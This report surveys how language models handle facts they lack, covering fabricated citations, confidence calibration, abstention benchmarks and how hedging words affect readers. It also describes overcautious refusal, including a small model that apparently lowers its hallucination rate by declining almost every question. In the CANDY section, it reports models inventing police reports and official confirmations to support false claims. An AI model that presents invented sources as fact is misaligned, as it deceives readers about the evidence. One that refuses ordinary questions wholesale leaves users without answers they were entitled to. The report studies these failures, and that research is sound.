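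To test whether these signals affect behavior, the researchers strengthened or removed them while asking the chat version of Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question. Removing it made refusals much rarer, and strengthening the "known" signal reduced them slightly. In one case, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer after the "known" signal was strengthened. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

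The "unknown" signal also interferes with recall. Models retrieve a fact partly through attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads carry facts from the name to the position where the model writes its answer, and the "unknown" signal makes them attend less to the name.

A model is likely to recognize the name of the Bureau of Industry and Security in a question about an order from last week, because the name appears in years of text. If recognizing the name is enough to turn off the default of declining to answer, the model will start to answer without any information about the order. A new office with an unfamiliar name might be safer to ask about, because the default would stay on.

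Ferrando and colleagues' experiments don't test this directly. None of their entities were agencies, and an entity counted as "known" if the model got just two facts about it right, so the model could have lacked others. They compared entities the model had some information about with entities it had none about, while a policy question often combines a well-known agency with an unknown event. Researchers could test this case by asking a model about the same invented order, attributing it to a famous agency in some questions and an obscure one in others.

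Results from newer models suggest that a familiar name doesn't always trigger an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about the latest news, even though many of them presumably named well-known people and organizations. The instruction not to speculate may have contributed to these refusals.

The default also controls whether the model answers, whereas filler in a summary is often one false detail among several correct ones. Once the model has written "The order, signed by", a name has to follow. Kalai and Vempala point out that models are unlikely to stop there and admit ignorance, because people rarely do so in the text that models learn from.

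### Stock sentences about breaking news

In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what models write when they have no information about an event. They collected 20,435 true and false claims, most of them from Chinese fact-checking sites and news organizations and dated between March 2017 and October 2024, and asked 19 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge them. These models are now old. Their average accuracy was 77.3% on claims from before a model's cutoff and 70.4% on later ones.

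Eleven of the models also explained their verdicts on 2,000 claims each. Human annotators found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations. The most common flaw, found in 1,703 explanations, was fabricated support for the verdict. One false claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police had found that no such case occurred, but a model judged the claim true, cited a police report on the suspect's motive and added that the local government had confirmed the number of victims.

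The researchers examined 100 breaking news items more closely and found that models often imitated the style of a news report. In a typical reply, the model wrote that "official institutions have emphasized the incident" and that broadcasters such as CCTV and the BBC had covered it widely. Such stock sentences made up 30% of replies on breaking social news. The paper's main text and appendix describe this figure differently, so it may refer only to flawed explanations.

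The statistical argument helps explain these sentences. Official statements and media coverage accompany most events in the news, so a model can learn the wording that cites them as a pattern, much as it learns spelling. This wording is usually accurate when the event is real, but it is always false when the event is invented. It especially misleads readers who want to know what a claim is based on, because "according to the police report" makes filler look documented. A summary of a new regulation could contain the same kind of sentence, citing an agency instead of the police.

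CANDY offers only indirect evidence about policy. Models fabricated details and made factual errors most often on claims about society and disasters, and CANDY lists "speculative policy clauses" among the details they invented there. Political claims were among the easier ones to judge, with an average accuracy of 80%, compared with 74% for society and 69% for disasters. CANDY classes society and disasters as time-sensitive and politics as knowledge-based, so recency may matter more than subject. But the claims also differed in other ways, and judging a claim true or false is easier than listing a rule's provisions.

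The wording of a request also affected how much the models made up. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had fabricated support and reversed them, so that each denied the event. The model still fabricated support in 93% of its responses. When they turned the claims into questions, it did so in 14%. Because they had chosen claims on which the model had already failed, some of the improvement might have come from asking again, but this effect was probably small, since the model failed so often on the reversed claims. A user who writes "Summarize the new rule on data centers" is asserting that the rule exists, and an assistant may be less likely to invent its contents if the user first asks whether there is such a rule.

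## Measuring a model's confidence in each claim

A model can word a guess the same way as a documented fact, so researchers look for a difference inside the model. They estimate a confidence score for each claim, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim is to be correct. An assistant could then hedge claims with low scores or leave them out.

### Scoring five policy claims

If the scores are calibrated, claims with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from this ideal. Researchers sort N claims into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct claims, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

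ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each confidence, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Zero is the best value for both measures. The table applies them to five claims from the imagined summary of the Fable 5 export controls, using made-up confidence scores. Assistant A varies its scores, while assistant B gives every claim 0.6.

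| Claim | Outcome | A's confidence | A's squared error | B's confidence | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controls began on June 12 | Correct | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations | Correct | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Nineteen days passed between suspension and return | Correct | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
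| Jeffrey Kessler signed the directive | False | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The directive rested on the AI Diffusion Rule | False | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.154 | | 0.240 |

To compute A's ECE, we put the three scores of 0.9 in one bin and the other two in a second. The first bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 100%, a gap of 0.1. The second has an average confidence of 0.6 and no correct claims, a gap of 0.6. The ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.1 + 2/5 × 0.6 = 0.30. B has a single bin with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is zero.

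B is perfect by this measure, but its scores don't help identify the two false claims. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant score of 0.6 to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A has the better Brier score because that measure depends on both. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all five claims in one bin, A's ECE would be 0.18. Five claims are far too few for either measure to mean much, and real tests use hundreds or thousands.

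### Three ways to read confidence

The probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote are the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway, although some companies don't release them. Their main weakness is that they measure confidence in the wording rather than in the claim. They can be too low when a claim can be worded in several ways. "July 1" and "the first of July" are the same date, but they split its probability between them. They can also be too high. Once a model has written "signed by Under Secretary Jeffrey", the next word is almost certain to be "Kessler", whoever signed the order.

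A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This uses only a few extra tokens and works with any assistant, but the numbers tend to be too high. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answered 34.5% of factual questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.383 and a Brier score of 0.504, where lower is better for both. Giving 0.345 for every answer would have produced a much better Brier score of 0.226. After training for calibration, the Brier score fell to 0.166, which is better than a constant could achieve at that accuracy. They argue that the original model already had a weak internal signal of its reliability and that training mostly made the stated number follow that signal.

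The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 9 of 20 answers name Kessler as the signatory, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.45. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups, so the two ways to write July 1 count as the same answer. Sampling 20 answers takes about 20 times as much computation as sampling one, and the method also needs a way to judge which answers agree.

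Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. A model whose training data ended before an agency postponed a rule may give the original start date in all 20 sampled answers. Sampling is therefore better at detecting guessed details, which often vary between answers, than outdated facts. Even a guess can recur across answers if the model assigns it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

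The method used to estimate a model's internal confidence can change the conclusion about how well its words match that confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three such methods to seven models that write out their reasoning before answering, and the results differed even on identical reasoning. The paper suggests that a model may have no single signal of uncertainty that it could put into words.

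### What a good signal can and can't filter out

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assistant A scores 1.0 on the five claims and assistant B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most values for realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85, whichever signal researchers used. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Of these tasks, writing biographies is perhaps the most similar to summarizing policy events, because both require many specific facts in a few paragraphs. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

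In a simulation, a well-calibrated model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71). When the model declined its least confident answers until the error rate among the rest fell to 5%, it also lost 52% of its correct answers. In a draft with 75 true claims and 25 false ones, that would mean deleting 39 true claims. The loss of correct answers is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

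Yona and colleagues conclude that assistants should keep many uncertain claims and mark them as uncertain. Few people would want a summary of a new law that leaves out half of the provisions it would have gotten right.

### Factual and faithful calibration

The factual calibration defined so far compares a model's confidence with the truth. A 2024 paper by Yona and others introduced the idea of faithful calibration. It compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by repeated sampling. Under this standard, "I'm not sure" should mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if someone asked again.

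*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula for a response of L sentences:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/L) Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

Decisiveness is how certain sentence i sounds to a human reader, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model without search writes three sentences about the June directive:

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
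|---|---|---|---|
| The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Jeffrey Kessler signed the directive. | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The directive probably relied on the AI Diffusion Rule. | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The response scores 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82. The last sentence is false but perfectly faithful, because its wording exactly matches the model's confidence. The overall score is also fairly high, even though the second sentence presents a guess as fact.

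A model could get a high average score by sounding certain on easy questions. Researchers therefore often weight each level of internal confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Yona and colleagues reported model scores of 0.5 to 0.7.

More recently, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, describe faithful calibration as a challenge even for frontier models. They report that prompting a model to reflect on its uncertainty helps somewhat but reduces accuracy, and that a dedicated training method gives better results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that such prompts didn't carry over reliably to reasoning models, and that training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful.

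However, Yona and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. Both findings can be right if they concern different standards. Reasoning might bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy without making its wording better reflect how consistent its answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

For policy summaries, the two standards matter at different points. A faithful assistant would flag an uncertain guess about who signed an order, but it would still state an outdated start date with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call this kind of error an "honest mistake" and expect that only better knowledge will remove it.

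### One score for each claim

A single confidence score for a whole summary is of little use. Suppose a summary has eleven claims, nine with a confidence of 0.99 and two invented details with a confidence of 0.2. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eleven are correct is about 4%, which might lead a reader to discard the nine good claims. The average confidence is 85%, which might lead a reader to trust the two invented ones.

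Guo, Gu and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning. If one step is unreliable, a final score can't show which one. They also trained a model to write a marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning, early enough to look something up.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues score each sentence, which they consider a better balance of efficiency and readability than scoring each claim. That may be enough for answers with one fact per sentence, but official prose is denser. In the imagined summary, a low score for the sentence about why the bureau acted would cast doubt on both the disputed motive and the bureau's well-established role in administering export rules.

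To score claims by sampling, software would have to split the draft into atomic claims, turn each into a question that doesn't reveal the answer ("Who signed the June 12 directive?") and ask the model each question repeatedly. A draft with eleven claims, sampled 20 times each, would require 220 short answers. An assistant could save money by checking only names, dates, thresholds and legal citations. It could also ask each question with the source document in context and again without it. A fact that the model gives only when the document is present probably comes from the document, while one that it gives either way might come from memory.

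### Benchmarks that allow "I don't know"

Most tests of factual knowledge count only correct answers, so guessing never lowers a score. Some newer tests also count wrong answers and abstentions, but they differ in how much weight they give each. For example, on 100 questions about regulations, a cautious model might answer 40 and get 36 right, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 60 right. One common measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. It gives the cautious model 0.51 and the bold one 0.60. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones reverses the order, with 32 for the cautious model and 20 for the bold one.

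Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, chose subtraction. Their benchmark had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The models had no search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions,

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a), and

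hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right. It is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong. In 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

The scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table converts some published results into shares of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and for Gemini's accuracy are approximate because they were calculated from rounded scores.

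| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model in this ranking, but it gave a wrong answer to about 70% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable, though it also gave fewer correct ones. If the same pattern held for policy questions, Gemini would be the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, while Fable would be the better source of leads to check.

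Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on such tests mostly by learning more facts, and less by getting better at recognizing what they don't know. The Claude results fit this view. When Fable 5 set a record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed it to higher accuracy rather than fewer hallucinations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net result is slightly lower.

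Gemini 4 Carbon fits the view less well. On SimpleQA Verified, a Google benchmark of short factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that most frontier models answered nearly every question, while those that abstained more often lost many correct answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. Carbon appears to come much closer to doing so, but it was tested on different questions and explicitly told to abstain when unsure.

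The SimpleQA Verified benchmark tests the kind of detail found in a policy summary. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that 18% of the benchmark's questions are about politics and that the answers to 61% are dates, people or numbers.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded at one point was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that presumably declined almost every question. The company's overall index of model intelligence gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

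### Little evidence around the cutoff

These benchmarks barely test recent events. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions first became answerable in 2025, and SimpleQA Verified builds on questions that OpenAI released in 2024. A model could do well on both and still be badly calibrated about last month's regulations.

Little direct evidence shows how confidence scores change just before and after a cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues came closest with their weekly news questions, but they recorded refusals, not confidence. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals suggest that it could often distinguish events it had information about from those it didn't, while GPT-OSS-120B mostly kept answering. Asking for a confidence score with each weekly question would show whether calibration worsens before the cutoff or only after it.

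In a small test reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether it had reliable knowledge of each of 20 news topics with developments after its October 2023 cutoff. They also asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It answered yes for 12 topics, all with a confidence of 4, and no for the other eight, all with a confidence of 1.

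The 12 included Donald Trump's trials and the California wildfires. The model knew earlier parts of these stories, so a 4 isn't clearly wrong, but a user asking about a conviction in 2024 would get no warning from it. The model also reported having no reliable knowledge of Project 2025, a set of policy proposals that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, began in 2022. Its training data may have contained too little about the project, or the self-report may have been wrong.

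### Asking a model for the basis of its verdict

The same study went further and asked the model why it believed what it did. GPT-4o had written 800 false claims about the eight topics that GPT-4o-mini said it didn't know. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim true, false or uncertain and chose one of four labels for the basis of its verdict:

| Basis the model named | Meaning | Claims | Average confidence (1–5) |
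|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Specific facts from training | 1 | Not reported |
| General knowledge | Enough background to refute the claim | 370 | 4.36 |
| Pattern recognition | The claim resembles a known conspiracy story | 31 | Not reported |
| No basis | Nothing reliable to go on | 398 | 2.31 |

The labels roughly match some of the categories used for summaries. Factual recall corresponds to a recalled claim, and general knowledge to an inferred one. For example, a model can use general knowledge to reject the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, without having read anything about its 2024 meeting. If the model stated a verdict with no basis as fact, that verdict would be filler. No label corresponds to attested claims because the model had no documents.

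The researchers then had the model, answering as 50 simulated Americans, rate a sample of the false claims and 40 true ones for believability on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, it rated the true claims only 0.28 points above the false ones for which it had reported no basis, but 1.27 points above those for which it had reported general knowledge. The labels therefore had some predictive value, since the model's ratings barely separated true claims from the false ones for which it had reported no basis.

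This support is weaker than it looks because both comparisons used the same true claims, so the whole difference comes from how believable the false ones seemed. Claims about microchips may be sillier than claims about a bridge collapse. The model might have both labeled the microchip claims "general knowledge" and rated them low because they were silly, without any insight into where its verdicts came from. Guo, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the labels come from the model's own reports and that they didn't inspect its training data.

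Results from a second model raise a similar doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a cutoff of January 2025, after the 2024 events in the study. Yet it reported no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims in the main sample, close to GPT-4o-mini's 108. The researchers found this unsurprising, because nobody had published these invented claims and a model's training data could cover an event without including anything that refutes them. The result could also mean that the label depends more on the claim than on the model's training data.

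The study also provides almost no evidence about the label that would matter most in a policy summary, "I recall this from training." The model named factual recall once in 800 verdicts, and the researchers asked for a basis only for false claims, so the results can't show whether that label is reliable. Researchers could test the label on an open model with searchable training data by asking for the basis of each claim and then checking whether the data contains the fact.

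Even a well-tested label might miss the worst errors. Yona and colleagues describe an attempt to train models to report their mistakes, which worked for deliberate safety violations but not for hallucinations. They argue that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. If they are right, a model could label a guess about who signed an order as "no basis", but a model that had learned the wrong name would probably label that name as factual recall.

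## Wording that marks the source and wording that marks the likelihood

An assistant that has a confidence score for each claim still has to put those scores into words. It can use hedges, such as "probably", to show how likely a claim is to be true, and source markers, such as "the notice states" or "I infer", to show where the claim came from. A policy summary may need both, since an official letter can contain a wrong citation and an inference from two dates can be almost certain. Some languages build source markers into their grammar, while intelligence agencies and climate scientists have written detailed rules for hedges.

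### Grammar that marks the source

The Turkish sentences *o gitti* and *o gitmiş* both translate as "he went". The first implies that the speaker saw him go, or is at least sure that he did, while the second implies that the speaker inferred it or heard about it. Linguists call an element like *-miş* an evidential. Pomo, an indigenous language of California, has an evidential for sounds. The ending of *čhéemul-nme*, "it rained", shows that the speaker heard the rain. The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald has described five evidentials in Tariana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. They distinguish what the speaker saw, sensed in some other way, inferred from visible results, assumed from general knowledge or heard from others.

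Evidentials mark the source of a claim, not its likelihood. A Pomo speaker who reports hearing rain may have mistaken another sound for it. But speakers of a language like Tariana can't easily leave the source out, whereas English speakers can. Some English words convey both source and likelihood. "Apparently", for instance, suggests that the writer inferred or heard something, and also weakens the claim.

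### Kent's odds

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official soon asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, while the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

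Kent and a colleague drew up a table of phrases and probabilities. They began with eleven phrases, but decided that intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Kent reserved "possible" for important outcomes whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted analysts to use it without adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct". He warned that readers who met too many trivial "possibles" might stop noticing the important ones.

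His list of synonyms for "probable" included "we believe" and "we estimate". An assistant's statement "I believe the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the model is recalling a fact from training, or that it assigns the claim a probability of about 75%.

Kent also wanted readers to be able to tell facts from judgments. In his example, an officer describes aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer can state the runway's length as a fact because the photographs show it. The officer says the airfield is "almost certainly" military because that is a judgment based on strong but indirect evidence, such as the aircraft parked there. Any prediction about whether the other country will lengthen the runway is close to guesswork, since its leaders may not have decided.

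### Rules that separate evidence from odds

Many of Kent's colleagues ignored or opposed the table, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. The idea returned after the Iraq War. Research from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required that intelligence agencies' reports be evaluated on how well they expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 the agencies got a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203.

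The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It gives analysts two sets of terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
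| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Two of the directive's other rules are at least as useful for policy summaries. The first requires analysts to distinguish the intelligence they used from their own assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would change if it were wrong.

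The directive's second rule is that analysts may not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence," in the same sentence as a likelihood. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, rather than the chance of the event. Combining the two can confuse readers. For example, "We have low confidence that a delay is likely" might lead them to think that a delay is unlikely. Two sentences are clearer: "The agency will probably delay the rule. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on a single news report."

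The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes a similar distinction. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where possible, authors combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not interpret as probabilities. Authors who can estimate a probability with high confidence may use a likelihood term instead. "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%.

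The guidance also tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the likelihood. The phrase fits a coin toss, where there is evidence that the odds are even, but not a court ruling the writer hasn't read. An assistant with no information about whether a court upheld a rule should therefore say so rather than write "the court may have upheld the rule", which could sound like an estimate.

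These scales are hard to apply, even for the people who write the reports. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. The organizations also define "likely" differently. The directive's range is 55–80%. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO uses 60–90% and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses 66–90%.

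An assistant that summarizes reports from several of these bodies will therefore repeat the same word with different meanings. If it writes that a food additive is "likely" to be safe, a reader also can't tell whether EFSA made that judgment or the assistant is unsure what EFSA concluded. Writing "EFSA judges the additive likely to be safe" makes it clear that the hedge is EFSA's.

### What readers take the words to mean

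Fixed ranges do little to help readers who don't know them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested four of the directive's terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and estimated the lowest, highest and most probable figure the reports' writers had in mind.

The researchers then compared each participant's range with the official one by dividing the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap would be 10 percentage points out of 19, or 53%.

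With no guidance, the average overlap was 32%. It rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to a table of ranges, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term, helped much less. In a pilot test, only four of 12 people noticed the box. Wintle and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with IPCC sentences, in which participants opened the linked table only one time in eight.

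Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, asked 19 avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering one was "likely". Ten answered 50 or less, and the lowest answer was eight, possibly because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to someone whose job is to prevent deaths.

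People interpret some probability terms more consistently than others, at least on average. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey for the CIA that found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about many other terms. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies and found that "very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" 10%, although individual answers varied widely. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes from such research that probability words alone can cause serious misunderstandings.

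Hedges can also give readers a false impression of the evidence. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read a scientist's forecast that a certain rise in temperature was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups took this to mean a probability of about 20%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another experiment, readers thought that "unlikely" forecasts of temperature rise had weaker scientific support, but the difference was not statistically significant for rainfall forecasts.

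Suppose every available source agrees that a rule has little chance of starting in July. If an assistant writes "the rule is unlikely to start in July," some readers might think the sources conflict. Naming the sources would prevent this: "The agency and both industry groups expect the rule to start after July."

### Hesitant phrases that follow no evidence

Some of the hesitant phrases that language models use give no information about any particular claim. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) called this performed hesitancy and distinguished it from genuine markers of uncertainty. Genuine markers tie a claim to evidence ("we measured", "judging by the biopsy results") or indicate how likely it is ("probably"). Performed hesitancy sounds cautious without identifying what is uncertain or why. One example is calling a question "deeply nuanced" and saying it "admits no easy answers".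 Another is "it depends on how one defines causation", if the writer never discusses the definitions.

Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the human texts dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Another language model counted the markers:

| Writers | Performed markers per sentence | Genuine markers per sentence |
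|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.057 | 0.283 |
| Other human writers | 0.058 | 0.182 |
| Language models | 0.114 | 0.242 |

A typical model essay of about 105 sentences therefore contained around 12 performed markers, while an expert essay of 93 sentences contained about five. The models' use of genuine markers fell between that of the two human groups, but they added about twice as many performed ones. They also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for other writers. Bakhshi suggests that models may have learned endings such as "remains an open question" as a surface pattern.

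That explanation is plausible because "the issue is complex" fits almost any topic, so a model can learn where such phrases usually appear without learning anything about the evidence. The phrase is also hard to prove wrong. A model might write that a new rule's effects "will depend on many factors" and then invent the rule's start date in the next sentence.

Hedges help readers only if they are more common on weak claims than on strong ones. Suppose a long summary has 100 sentences, of which 20 are guesses and 80 are well supported. The table compares three imaginary assistants:

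| How the assistant hedges | Guesses hedged | Supported sentences hedged | Share of hedged sentences that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of sentences, at random | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 20% of sentences, at random | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 80% of guesses and 5% of other sentences | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The second assistant hedges twice as often as the first, but its hedges are no better a guide to which claims are guesses. The third hedges as often as the second, but mostly on claims that are guesses.

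Bakhshi's study doesn't show which of these assistants real models resemble, because he didn't check whether the claims were true or what they were based on. The study covered only English argumentative writing, and he did not formally check the language model's counts against those of human annotators. He also prompted the models, but not the human writers, to "engage honestly with uncertainty". He thinks this probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could also have increased it. A better test for policy summaries would be to give a model the same notice with and without the start date, then check whether its hedges moved to the date when it was missing.

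### How readers react to hedged answers

Small changes in wording can have large effects on trust. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answers to trivia questions after seeing different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
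| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 ratings. The smaller differences, such as 84% for "I am sure" and 88% for "I'm sure", may therefore be due to chance. The difference between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large for chance to explain.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested hedges in a more realistic task. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and everyone could search the internet. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. One group saw these answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other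 in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | Not applicable |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence, and made participants' own answers more accurate. General hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant in this comparison. However, people in the general group agreed with hedged answers less often than with unhedged ones (70.9% against 84.7%).

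Random hedges improved accuracy, so they must have reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so an equal reduction for both would have left accuracy unchanged. One possible explanation is that some participants checked an answer when they saw a hedge.

The benefit might not carry over to a more accurate assistant. Suppose random hedges reduce agreement with right answers by 4 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8. If half of the assistant's answers are wrong, readers' accuracy rises by 2 points. If only one in ten is wrong, accuracy falls by 2.8 points, because the hedges lead readers to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design advice for AI products, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

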